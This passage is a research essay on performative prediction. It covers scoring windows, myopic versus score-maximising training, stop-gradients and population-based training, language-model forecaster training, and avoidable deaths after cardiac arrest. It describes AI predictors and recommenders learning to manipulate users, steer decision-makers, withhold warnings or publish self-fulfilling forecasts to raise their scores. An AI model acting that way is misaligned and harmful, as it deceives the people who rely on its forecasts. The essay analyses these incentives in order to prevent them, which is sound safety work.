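When readers take an hour to react, influence rises and then falls as the window grows. It peaks at about 1.26 reaction times, which is 75 minutes for these readers and 13 seconds for the traders. Shortening the window from a day to 75 minutes would triple the influence available through the slow readers. The window would have to be shorter than about two and a half minutes to bring that influence below its one-day level. For the fast traders, each reduction in the window shown in the table makes the outcome easier to change.

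### Reactions that reverse after the score

The push in these examples lasts until the close, however far off that is. Many reactions don't last, as when other investors sell an overpriced share. A simple way to represent this is to let a push of m shrink to

m(T) = m e^(−T/ρ),

where ρ is the time over which it fades. Suppose that the 2 basis points arrive at once and that ρ is one hour, again an assumed value. The push then changes the result in about 7.3 percent of five-minute windows and 3.6 percent of fifteen-minute windows, and almost never in a one-day window. In the five-minute window the reversal has barely begun when the operator takes the score. Real reversals can be much faster, and in the Bitcoin contracts that Dai and colleagues studied, part of the late price movement disappeared within ten seconds of settlement.

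Waiting longer to score a forecast reduces its effect on the scored outcome only when the reaction to it fades. A bank that failed because of a forecast will still have failed later, and a campaign that reached its target keeps the money. In such cases, a longer window gives slow readers more time to react without making the result more likely to be reversed.

### Influence that pays only at some horizons

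In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied AI systems that can change what their users want. They also found that a shorter horizon can either reduce or increase a system's incentive to influence people. The horizon here is the number of steps whose rewards a system tries to maximise, not the clock time before a single outcome is measured. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether shortening it helps. Some wanted systems to have short horizons so that they would have no reason to influence people, while others had found examples of influence that was rewarded within a single step, or argued that a longer horizon could remove some influence.

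Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three consequences of a shorter horizon. One is that a system cannot learn a form of influence that takes more steps than its horizon contains. Similarly, readers who react to a prediction after the scoring window closes cannot affect its score.

A system may be able to influence a user within a short horizon but score higher by not doing so. In one paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who at first dislikes them. The first showing loses the system 100 points and turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, after which each showing earns 100. Leaving him alone earns 10 points a step. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 points and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. The paper also proves a more general result for a simplified setting in which the user has two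 possible sets of preferences and cannot return from the second to the first. If changing the user leads to a higher average reward than the system could get otherwise, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

A short horizon can also exclude the losses that influence causes later. Clickbait brings a recommender more reward at first, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. With a one-step horizon, clickbait is the best choice for a user who still trusts the recommender, because the effect of the lost trust falls outside the horizon. A recommender that always looks more than one step ahead does better with ordinary news. If the horizon instead has a fixed end, the best policy in this example is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, because there are no later rewards to lose. Moving the fixed end later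 postpones the clickbait but doesn't remove it.

Clickbait differs from a price that falls back after the prediction is scored, because the click is not reversed and the harm appears in the user's later choices. Measuring the same click a week later would therefore not discourage clickbait. The score would have to include what the user did afterwards.

A longer horizon can also create new problems. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a recommender with a longer horizon might learn to make its users addicted. Lengthening the horizon can also switch the incentive for a given kind of influence on or off more than once. In another of their constructed examples, inaction earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative. Influence earns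 more in total than inaction only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. They also construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and at no even one, though they consider such repeated switching very unlikely in practice.

Their three consequences leave out how unrelated movement dilutes a push. This dilution matters more for market prices than for their examples, most of which have no randomness. Because of it, a longer window can protect a price even when the push never reverses.

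### Outcomes that a shorter window protects

A shorter window reduces a prediction's influence most when the causes of the outcome are already in place and the people who might change it react slowly. For example, many of the people who will be counted as Covid-19 cases in the next few days are already infected. The same may be true of traffic over the next few minutes, if most of the drivers are already on the road and few will see a new forecast in time. Changes that take months, such as changes in reading habits or borrowing, can have little effect on these outcomes.

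A short window gives much less protection against influence on prices and clicks, because traders can react within seconds and a person can click on a recommended video as soon as it appears. Shortening the window from a day to five minutes removes little of the reaction. For a price, it also removes most of the unrelated movement, so the reaction makes up a larger share of the change being scored.

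People react slowly to predictions about loan repayment and graduation, but these outcomes also take a long time to resolve. A bank can't score a five-year repayment forecast after a week. It could instead score a forecast of the next monthly payment, but a borrower might make that payment and still default later. Rubi and Johannes's objection that short windows rule out long-term questions therefore applies to many of the cases where people react slowly enough for a short window to help.

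A short window, where it works, protects the outcome only until scoring. The one-hour readers of the campaign forecast still react after the 17 minutes, but their reactions do not affect the score. The protection also depends on how quickly readers react. If software that reacts in ten seconds replaced those readers, the best forecast under the same 17-minute window would rise from 81.7 percent back to 90, even with the same predictor and scoring rule.

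## What short-sighted training removes and what it leaves

A scoring window limits how far readers can move an outcome before the operator scores the prediction. How a predictor uses the remaining influence depends on how its developers trained it. Researchers often call the safer kind of training short-sighted, or myopic, but the term can mean that any of three different things is short.

A question's scoring window can be shorter than the horizon of the training objective. A system that forecasts a price every hour has a one-hour window, but if its developers train it on its total score for the year, its horizon is a year. The trained model's goals, meaning the results its behaviour aims at, are separate from both. Training shapes these goals but doesn't set them directly.

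In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, which illustrates the difference with an imaginary model called Requiem. Its forecasts for the next month are excellent, but when asked about an election three months away, it gives polished reasoning that turns out to be poor. Its developers could check only forecasts that resolved within about a month, so during training they graded longer ones on how good they looked at the time. Although the election question takes three months to resolve, Requiem is trying to give an answer that a grader would rate highly today.

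A myopic predictor, which counts only its score on the current question, has no reason to shape later ones. In the crowdfunding example, suppose that a forecast of 100 percent tonight would attract so many backers that tomorrow's campaign was certain to succeed. That forecast has an expected score of 0.68 tonight, slightly less than the 0.692 for the best forecast of 90 percent, but it makes a perfect score of 1 possible tomorrow. A predictor that counted both nights would publish 100 percent. A myopic one would publish 90 percent, which is still an exaggeration, because the whole gain from exaggerating that much is in tonight's score.

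### Where each kind of training leads

The simplest method is supervised learning on past events. Developers show the model what people knew before each event, compare its forecast with what happened, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. The outcomes are already on record, so a forecast that could have swung an election doesn't get a better score for that influence.

The model may still influence events after its release. If 30 percent of comparable banks in its training records suffered a run, the newspaper's AI announces a 30 percent chance of one. Readers find this fairly reassuring, and the true chance falls to 24.6 percent. If the developers repeatedly retrain the AI on new data, its forecast moves to 24.6 percent, then to about 19.5, and approaches the fixed point at 10. If the records had come from a panic in which 70 percent of banks suffered runs, retraining would have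 raised the forecast to the fixed point at 90.

Other systems learn continuously from live outcomes. Raising a forecast p slightly changes both its mismatch with the true chance and the true chance itself. Under the quadratic score, the two effects together change the expected score at the rate

4(f(p) − p) + α(4p − 2).

Now suppose the developers wait for the outcome, then calculate how the score would have changed if the forecast had been different but the outcome the same. They adjust the model in proportion to 4(1 − p) if the event happened and −4p if it didn't. The average adjustment is proportional to 4(f(p) − p), which is the first term and covers only the mismatch.

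Treutlein and Hudson analyse this arrangement in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The gradient is the rate of change that determines which way training adjusts the model, and a *stop-gradient* blocks the part of it that comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome. The remaining part is zero only when the forecast is accurate, so training can settle only at a fixed point, or at 0 or 100 percent if the forecast reaches the end of the scale. With small enough steps, it settles at fixed points where the slope of the response function is below 1. In the bank example, the forecasts of 10 and 90 percent meet that condition, but the forecast of 60 percent does not, because the slope there is about 1.2.

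Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, by contrast, treats the forecast as an action, tries slightly different ones, and makes those that scored well more likely in future, regardless of why they scored well. If a system publishes 80 percent for some campaigns and 90 percent for similar ones, the first group will average 0.680 points and the second 0.692, so training pushes towards 90. Treutlein and Hudson point out that this makes the performatively optimal prediction the target again. The same is true of a system that keeps a running estimate of the score each forecast earns and picks the forecast with the highest estimate.

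The table shows where small adjustments lead under each method, with a sensitivity of 0.2 in the campaign example.

| Question and starting forecast | With a stop-gradient | With the whole effect rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign, from 80% | Forecast 80%, true chance 80% | Forecast 90%, true chance 82% |
| Bank run, from 50% | Forecast 10%, true chance 10% | Forecast 3.1%, true chance 8.2% |
| Bank run, from 70% | Forecast 90%, true chance 90% | Forecast 100%, true chance 94.6% |

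Weak influence is hard to learn from scores alone, because luck affects any one score far more than the influence does. In the campaign example, a developer would need to try each forecast in about 17,000 campaigns before the difference of 0.012 points was twice its standard error. If the sensitivity were 0.9, a forecast of certainty would average 0.96 points, and about 16 campaigns per forecast would be enough. Policy gradients are therefore most likely to find influence where it is strongest.

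*Joint Scoring Rules* includes a small experiment on the blocked term. A model predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used its predictions to choose one. When the training gradient ran through that choice, the model learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. This raised its accuracy on the chosen actions, but its accuracy over all eight fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving at that point. Blocking the gradient through the choice then reduced the manipulation in a model that had already learned it.

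### Accuracy without a choice of outcome

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performatively stable* if, with the outcomes it produces held fixed, no other prediction would score better. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a prediction is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. For example, if publishing a forecast leads to a true chance of 82 percent, the best forecast is 82 percent, so the published forecast is stable only if it was already 82 percent.

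Treutlein and Hudson prove a related result about *regret*, the amount by which a better forecaster would have outscored the actual one. They compare a learner with an expert who knows the true chances that the learner's own forecasts produced. Under mild conditions, the learner is *no-regret*, meaning its average regret per question shrinks to zero, if and only if the error in its forecasts also shrinks to zero. Even then, the forecasts may keep switching between fixed points.

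By this measure, a forecaster who always says 90 percent in the campaign example has a regret of 0.0128 points per question, because an expert would have said 82 percent. If we instead compare scores with what another forecast would have earned, including its effect on the outcome, the honest forecaster has a regret of 0.012 points. A learner with no regret by this second measure has learned to influence the campaign, so a no-regret guarantee is little evidence of safety unless we know which comparison it uses.

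A stable outcome is not necessarily good either, since the 90 percent forecast in the bank example is also stable. Under a stop-gradient, the starting forecast and the details of the procedure determine which fixed point the system reaches, regardless of the effect on depositors. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer such systems to ones that maximise their score, because their forecasts are honest and they do not select among fixed points for a goal that people might not share. They think predictors would be safest if they only answered questions about things they cannot influence.

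### How an outer search brings the incentive back

Developers usually try many training settings and keep the ones that perform best. This outer search may reward influence even when the inner training does not. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search that ranks learning algorithms by their total score over an episode, which would favour algorithms that exploit their influence even if the original algorithm had a stop-gradient.

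Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. For example, a recommender has an incentive to drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict. An algorithm that gets no feedback about its effect on who comes back will not learn to drive them away, even though the incentive is present.

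One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point on the current step and gains a full point on the next. The developers tell the agent to maximise only the current reward, so it should always defect. In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other on the next step.

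Ordinary training almost never led to the far-sighted behaviour in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, with slightly altered settings. With this addition, learners in large populations often cooperated, even though the performance measure had not changed.

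Longer horizons explain only part of this. Population-based training revealed the incentive even when it compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that learners who cooperate now have usually cooperated on the previous step too, so they are receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when they are compared. They tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, using no outer search and giving no weight to future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. A forecasting service whose policy changes slowly has the same problem, since a bold forecast today may score well because of how yesterday's bold forecasts affected the audience.

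They also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article raises interest in similar ones, and users who dislike what they see come back less. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra drift appeared only above 60 percent accuracy. The simulation had some drift built in, so the finding is that population-based training increased it.

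Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's actions go to the next learner. Rotation brought cooperation close to the ordinary level in most versions of the two tests, though cooperation still reached 20 percent with small populations and very frequent comparisons. It did not work well for the recommender. In both tests, the influence was rewarded on later steps, so the results concern how easily myopia fails. Rotation would not prevent a forecast from improving its own score.

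Selection can also happen outside the training code. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists economic competition as one way influence could arise without anyone training for it. A company selects in this way if it releases several versions of a forecaster to separate audiences and keeps the one with the best record.

### How developers train language-model forecasters

Most recent work on training language models to forecast uses questions whose answers already exist. Developers ask about events that happened after the model's general training ended, which it has never read about, so they can score its forecasts immediately. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 such questions, dated July 2024 to January 2025, with the logarithmic score as the reward. On 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's average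 squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. They describe the outcomes as independent of the model, which is true for events that were over before training began. They did not evaluate a deployed model that learns from events its forecasts may have affected.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports similar work from March 2026. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 means always answering 50 percent and 100 means perfect foresight. This was slightly better than the leading general models in the comparison. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. *Curating the Future* generated questions from old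 news and used an offline archive to keep later information from leaking in.

These projects use reinforcement learning, but the outcomes are as fixed as in supervised learning, so a model can't earn reward by influencing them. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on live events instead. At eight each evening, the system gave a model up to 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature would fall within a certain range. At half past eight the following evening, it looked up the answers, discarded the roughly 36 percent of questions that had none yet, and updated the model. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days.

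The project's scoring window is about a day, and each reward covers one question. The system stores the forecasts until the answers arrive, and no one who might act on them reads them during training. A forecast of the temperature in Dallas could not change that temperature even if people read it. Forecasts could in principle influence the answers to other questions in the project's benchmark, such as those on hog prices, but only if someone with enough money acted on them.

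Even when forecasts have readers, the usual training algorithm might not reward influence. Turtel and colleagues, Mantic and FutureWorld all use versions of *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO. The model makes several forecasts of the same question, all are scored against the same outcome, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group for one campaign contains forecasts of 80 and 90 percent, and the operator publishes the second, which makes the true chance 82 percent. The forecast of 90 percent scores 0.06 points more than the other if the campaign succeeds and 0.34 less if it fails, so it scores 0.012 less on average. Publishing it made success more likely, but the forecast of 80 percent also received most of the benefit.

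Separate campaigns gave the opposite result, with the 90 percent forecast scoring 0.012 points higher. So whether policy gradients reward influence depends on which forecasts the algorithm compares. *Joint Scoring Rules* uses essentially the same subtraction to make predictors compete. The protection disappears if each sampled answer goes to a different person and produces its own outcome, as personal advice would.

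Tests of trained forecasters also rarely let forecasts influence outcomes. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, evaluated a forecasting agent on 400 past cases from the benchmark ForecastBench, whose outcomes its forecasts could not affect. For questions taken from prediction markets, the agent also saw the market price at the time. Its search results were filtered to keep it from reading the answers, but a second model still found later information in about 1.5 percent of the retained results. Live benchmarks prevent such leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but the forecasts could influence those events if they reach people who can act on them. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, list self-fulfilling forecasts among the risks of wider use, and give the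 example of a predicted recession that unsettles investors.

In the closest experiment, forecasts set the outcome. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, placed language models in a simulated market where six agents forecast an asset's price for 50 periods and earned more for smaller errors. The current price was the sum of the average forecast of the next price and a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. Prices settled near the asset's underlying value of 60 with some of the 15 models, but others produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In mixed markets, advanced models adapted to less sophisticated ones and made higher profits at their expense, sometimes making prices more volatile.

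When an agent in this market raises its forecast by 10, the current price rises by about 1.6, and that price determines the score of the agent's previous forecast. An agent could therefore use each new forecast to move the price toward its previous one. However, the profits that Saxena and colleagues report could come from predicting the other agents well. The models were also already trained, so the profits did not change them. No published experiment appears to show a language model learning to raise its forecasting score by influencing real events, but almost none of the training so far has given a model the opportunity to do so.

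### A distant forecast made of short ones

Developers want forecasts of events that are too distant to serve as rewards. Lee and colleagues suggested replacing an unavailable outcome with the model's own later forecast, because it draws on newer information. Arun's recursive forecasting extends this to a chain of forecasts and is intended for models like Requiem that mainly optimize for near-term reward.

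For an election on November 7, the developers ask the model in August to predict its September answer, in September to predict its October answer, and in October to forecast the election. Each answer is scored about a month later, the first two against the model's next answer and the last against the election result. If the August model can foresee a mistake in the September answer, the September model would score better by avoiding it, so the best strategy at every step is to forecast the election. Without the real result at the end, the model could score well with any answers that agreed with one another.

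Arun compares the method to temporal difference learning, a standard technique that trains each estimate towards the next one. The method is mainly meant to give a capable model a reason to use the ability it already has, so the model must believe that the developers will carry out the plan. A bias shared by the forecasts can build up. If each forecast under a squared-error score adds one percentage point of optimism, the October answer is one point too high, the September answer two and the August answer three. Arun notes that such a bias can grow exponentially under the logarithmic score. Training on the errors at each link should reduce the bias.

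Arun warns that forecasts can be self-fulfilling, and expects the method to work best when the forecast has little effect on the result. In one example from the post, several AI companies ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company then decides that waiting is too risky, and the forecast comes true largely because they read it. Arun adds that the problem could become much harder if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts.

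Short links do not protect against slow readers as short windows did. Suppose voters take about three months to react to the August forecast. By September, only 28 percent of its eventual effect has occurred, and a question that settled then would miss the rest. But a good September answer accounts for voters' reactions up to November, when 63 percent of the effect will have occurred. The August model's reward depends on that answer, so it reflects three months of influence even though it arrives after one.

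### Could a model find the strategy without training?

Training that never rewards influence might still produce a predictor that uses it, if the predictor can work out the strategy itself. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied to Demski's story by arguing that this would not happen by default. The machine's world model might include something called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but the machine would treat it like any other object. It would probably need special code to recognise that object as itself. It also could not take its own forecast as given when working out the consequences, because it would still be computing that forecast.

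Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that machine learning favours simple models, and that a model that had learned about its own behaviour would be storing the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its description of itself. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and would amount to the model recognising itself. John_Maxwell replied that a model might find its own outputs easy to predict without any notion of itself as an entity.

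Lukas Finnveden thought the answer depended on the training data. If forecasts affect the outcomes used in training, a thorough enough search will select models that find fixed points, because their predictions come true. Finnveden agreed that this behaviour was unlikely in a model trained only on data it could not affect and then frozen. Demski added that fixed points can arise without anyone deliberately searching for them. If someone often asks the machine what they will do and then does what it predicts, their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next answers make their behaviour even more regular.

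Much of this exchange is about whether a model would make self-fulfilling predictions at all. Choosing among them to get a higher score is a further step. Treutlein and Hudson describe a predictor with one part that sets the forecast to match its beliefs and another that updates those beliefs based on the forecast. The two parts agree only at a fixed point. Such a predictor would take its influence on the crowdfunding campaign into account and still publish 80 percent. It would publish 90 only if it prioritized a higher score over an accurate forecast.

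Training on past events cannot distinguish these two motives, because the outcomes are already fixed. A model that aims for accuracy and one that aims for a high score give the same answers and receive the same rewards. They would behave differently only once their forecasts could affect events. A language model also has habits from its earlier training, much of which may have rewarded high scores regardless of how it got them.

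Finnveden's argument is therefore a reason to think influence is less likely in a frozen forecaster trained on historical data, but it doesn't rule influence out. Researchers could test this by truthfully telling such a forecaster how much its answers will move the outcomes of a simulated campaign, then seeing whether it publishes 80 percent or 90 percent.

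## Why useful short-range predictions can change their outcomes

Developers have trained most forecasting models on questions where nobody could act on the answers. A forecast that nobody acts on cannot influence its outcome, but it also has little practical use, because a prediction is useful when it changes someone's decision. If the outcome will be known this evening, that person has to decide before then, inside the scoring window. If the decision also affects the outcome, the prediction is performative. This suggests that a short window can stop slow readers from influencing the outcome, but not everyone who has a use for the prediction.

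The weak point is the condition in the last step, because many useful decisions have no effect on the outcome.

### What a forecast is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which a person's average result improves when they can see a forecast before choosing what to do. Let U(a, p) be the average result of action a when the event has probability p, and let p₀ be the probability someone would assume without the forecast. Then

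value = E[maxₐ U(a, p)] − maxₐ U(a, p₀),

where maxₐ picks the best available action and E averages over the forecasts the person might receive. If the same action is best whatever the forecast, the value is zero.

Suppose that carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother for a commuter and getting caught in the rain without one is 5. She should then carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 20 percent. It rains on 30 percent of days, so without a forecast she carries it every day. Suppose she then gets a reliable forecast that gives an 80 percent chance of rain on a third of days and a 5 percent chance on the rest. She can leave the umbrella at home on those other two thirds of days, when her average bother from getting wet is 0.25 units. Her average daily bother falls from 1 unit to 0.5, so the forecast is worth 0.5 units a day.

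A reliable forecast that gave 40 percent on a third of days and 25 percent on the rest would earn a better accuracy score than a constant 30 percent. It would not help her, because she would still carry the umbrella every day. A perfect forecast would not help her either if it arrived after she had left the house.

### Why umbrellas don't cause rain

The commuter's forecast is useful and short-range, but it cannot influence the rain. In 2015, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues contrasted decisions like hers with the decision to do a rain dance. To decide whether to carry an umbrella, she only needs to know how likely rain is, whereas a rain dance is worth doing only if dancing causes rain.

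The formula above describes the umbrella case because it uses the same probability p for every action. When an action can change the event's probability, p has to become pₐ, the probability if the person takes action a. A decision can then help either by reducing the harm from the event, as carrying an umbrella does, or by changing how likely the event is. A prediction is performative only if it leads to decisions that change the event's probability. The argument that useful predictions influence their outcomes therefore holds only when users' decisions affect the outcome that determines the score.

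Whether a short-range prediction can change its outcome depends on exactly what it predicts. A rain forecast can't change the rainfall, but it can change how many umbrellas shops sell that day or how many people get soaked. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performative prediction, describes feedback loops as common in product recommendation and medical diagnosis but less so in weather prediction. If a weather service began to forecast traffic accidents on icy roads, its forecasts would be more prone to feedback, because drivers who read them might stay at home.

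Sensitivity depends on how much a forecast changes its users' actions and how much those actions change the event's probability. Suppose that raising a forecast by 10 percentage points makes another 5 percent of its users act, and that the event would become 40 points more likely if all of them acted. If the effect grows in proportion to the number who act, the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the value assumed for the crowdfunding campaign. The rain forecast may change what many people do, but its sensitivity is zero because their actions don't affect whether it rains.

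Influence doesn't require usefulness, however. The random crime forecasts in King and Mertens's thought experiment raised recorded crime even though they contained no information.

### Warnings that work

Many people consult predictions to prevent the predicted outcome. Mertens (2024) argues in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* that the purpose of diagnostic and prognostic tests is to prompt action that stops bad predictions from coming true. For example, a woman who learns that a BRCA gene mutation increases her risk of breast cancer may choose to have both breasts removed, which makes it practically impossible for the cancer to develop there.

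Hospitals also use models to predict which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a high predicted risk prompts extra follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) discusses job centres that offer training to people a model predicts will stay unemployed. In each case, if the help prevents the predicted outcome, the prediction is scored as wrong.

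A predictor could therefore raise its score by withholding a warning. Suppose that a road has a 90 percent chance of a jam at five o'clock. If a navigation service publishes a probability above 85 percent, enough drivers choose another route to cut the chance to 50 percent. At 85 percent or below, nobody changes route. On the quadratic scale used earlier, a forecast of 90 percent has an expected score of 0.18, because publishing it lowers the chance of a jam to 50 percent. A forecast of exactly 85 percent has an expected score of 0.815, because the chance stays at 90 percent. A predictor that maximised its score would understate the risk by 5 points, and drivers would probably be caught in the jam.

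No accurate forecast exists for this road, because the response jumps at 85 percent. Training with a stop-gradient would raise the forecast whenever it was at or below 85 percent and lower it whenever it was above, so the warning would keep appearing and disappearing.

Successful warnings also make it harder to learn from data. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how badly a model trained on a sample can perform on the whole population when people respond to its predictions. They apply one of these limits to German employment records. The limit becomes looser as more job seekers are sent to training programs because of the predictions.

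### Predicted deaths after cardiac arrest

The most thoroughly studied example of a prediction that may cause its own outcome comes from intensive care. Patients often remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Doctors then look for signs of severe brain damage, including missing reflexes, abnormal brain waves and high blood levels of a protein that damaged nerve cells release. If the outlook seems hopeless, they and the family may agree to withdraw life support, and the patient almost always dies. Current guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before withdrawing life support on these grounds, because no earlier sign reliably rules out recovery.

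Doctors have often acted sooner. In a North American trial that ran from 2007 to 2009, when the guidelines were less strict, 4,265 patients reached hospital and lived for at least an hour. Doctors withdrew life support from 919 of them within about three days because they expected a poor neurological outcome. All 919 died, making up a third of the deaths in the group. The odds of early withdrawal typically differed by nearly 60 percent between two randomly chosen hospitals, even after adjustment for differences between the hospitals.

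Some of these patients would have died anyway, but nobody can tell which ones once life support has ended. Researchers can only estimate how many patients in a group would have recovered.

One approach is to find similar patients whose treatment continued. A *propensity score* is the estimated probability that doctors would withdraw a patient's support early, given what was known about the patient. In the North American trial, researchers matched 916 of the patients who had died after early withdrawal with others who had similar scores but whose life support continued beyond that point. Of the comparison patients, 25 percent survived to leave hospital and 16 percent did so with fairly good function. If these rates held across the United States, about 2,300 deaths a year would be avoidable, including those of nearly 1,500 people who might have recovered well.

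*Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* reports a similar result for 2,688 patients at 24 hospitals. All 459 patients whose life support ended early died, while 21 percent of the matched patients had a good outcome. A statistical model estimated that 19 percent of the 459 would have had a good outcome if treatment had continued.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. The records in the North American trial lacked detailed information about the patients' neurological condition, which was what the doctors were judging. If they withdrew support from the patients with the worst brain damage, the comparison patients were less ill than they appeared, and the estimate of avoidable deaths is too high. The estimate could also be too low, because doctors later withdrew support from some of the comparison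 patients.

### Evidence from places that rarely withdraw treatment

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, addressed both problems by studying patients from South Korea and Italy, in groups where doctors rarely or never withdrew life support. They compared these patients with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support after the recommended 72 hours, typically on about the sixth day. They matched patients who had the same number of unfavourable neurological signs from the European guidelines.

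For patients with at least two such signs, the predictions appear to have been right. None of the 202 matched patients in Korea and Italy recovered well enough to live independently, though 15 percent of the Korean patients and 25 percent of the Italian ones were alive after six months, all with severe disability. A prediction of "death or severe disability" would therefore have come true even if treatment had continued, but for some patients a prediction of death came true only because treatment ended.

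But when the comparison includes patients with fewer signs, at most one of the matched patients whose treatment was withdrawn recovered well, compared with 18 percent of their Korean counterparts and 26 percent of their Italian ones. No patient with two signs recovered well, so excluding them raises the rate of good recovery to about 37 percent in Korea and 46 percent in Italy. Withdrawing treatment seems to have made the most difference where the evidence for a poor outcome was weakest.

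These comparisons have their own weaknesses. Lagebrant and colleagues found Korean matches for only 60 percent of the patients and Italian matches for a third. The countries also differ in other aspects of care, and most patients in the two trials had arrests that began with a heart problem, which was less common in Korea and Italy.

Another of their results suggests caution. When they matched all the eligible patients, including those whose treatment was never withdrawn, about 31 to 32 percent recovered well, both in trials where doctors withdrew treatment and in trials where doctors rarely withdrew it. If 18 percent of the 497 patients would have recovered with continued treatment, as a weighted estimate suggests, the overall rate should have been about 3 percentage points lower in the trials that allowed withdrawal. Better care in those trials could have hidden a gap of that size, or the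 true effect could be smaller than the matched patients suggest.

Another check is to ask experts whether patients who died might have recovered. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), 38 specialists reviewed 1,431 deaths at a single American centre. Of these patients, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook, and the rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four specialists estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if full treatment had continued. At least one of them put it at 1 percent or more in 64 percent of cases, but all of them did so in only 16 percent. In 86 percent of cases, they all put it below 10 percent.

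The specialists recognised patients who could recover. When the researchers mixed in 30 people who had done well, without revealing their outcomes, no estimate for them fell below the 25 to 50 percent band. But for the patients who died, there was no outcome to compare with the estimates. The specialists also knew that these patients had died, and they had trained in a field where a pessimistic prognosis can rarely be proved wrong.

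### What happens when doctors wait

The most recent evidence is more favourable to the predictions. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A third had a good outcome after a year, but none of the sixteen who had at least two unfavourable signs by the end of the second week did.

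A single early sign was much less reliable. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later recovered well had absent eye reflexes. By the end of the second week, only 1 of 33 did. Early predictions leave the most time for a decision, but here they were also the most likely to be wrong.

Sixteen patients are too few to rule out recovery, since seeing no recoveries is statistically compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 17 percent. Goetze and colleagues also excluded 39 patients because doctors had limited or withdrawn their treatment. These patients' measured signs were similar to or worse than those of patients who did badly, which makes it less likely that many could have recovered. However, the doctors could see the test results throughout, so the results may still have affected later care.

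Together, the studies support a narrower claim than the early ones did. When several signs agree and doctors have waited, the prediction probably causes few deaths among patients who would have recovered well. When the signs are few or early, it may cause many. No study has shown this with a randomised comparison, which would be unethical.

*Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* describes a study of early predictions within *STEPCARE*, a current trial of care after cardiac arrest. The trial allows a cleaner test of these predictions because its protocol says that doctors should not withdraw treatment on neurological grounds alone before 72 hours. Until then, an early prediction should be of no use in deciding whether to withdraw treatment, so it should have little influence on the outcome through that decision.

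The evidence shows how strongly an outcome can respond to a prediction within days. It doesn't suggest that doctors make gloomy predictions in order to be right, and nobody designed these tests to earn points for accuracy. But an automated predictor scored on the same outcome would have a troubling incentive to make forecasts that bring about the outcome they predict. Suppose a patient has a 20 percent chance of recovery if treatment continues. An honest forecast of an 80 percent chance of death, with no change in treatment, has an expected score of 0.68. If a forecast of 95 percent led doctors to end treatment, death would be practically certain and the score would be 0.995.

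### Accurate models that harm patients

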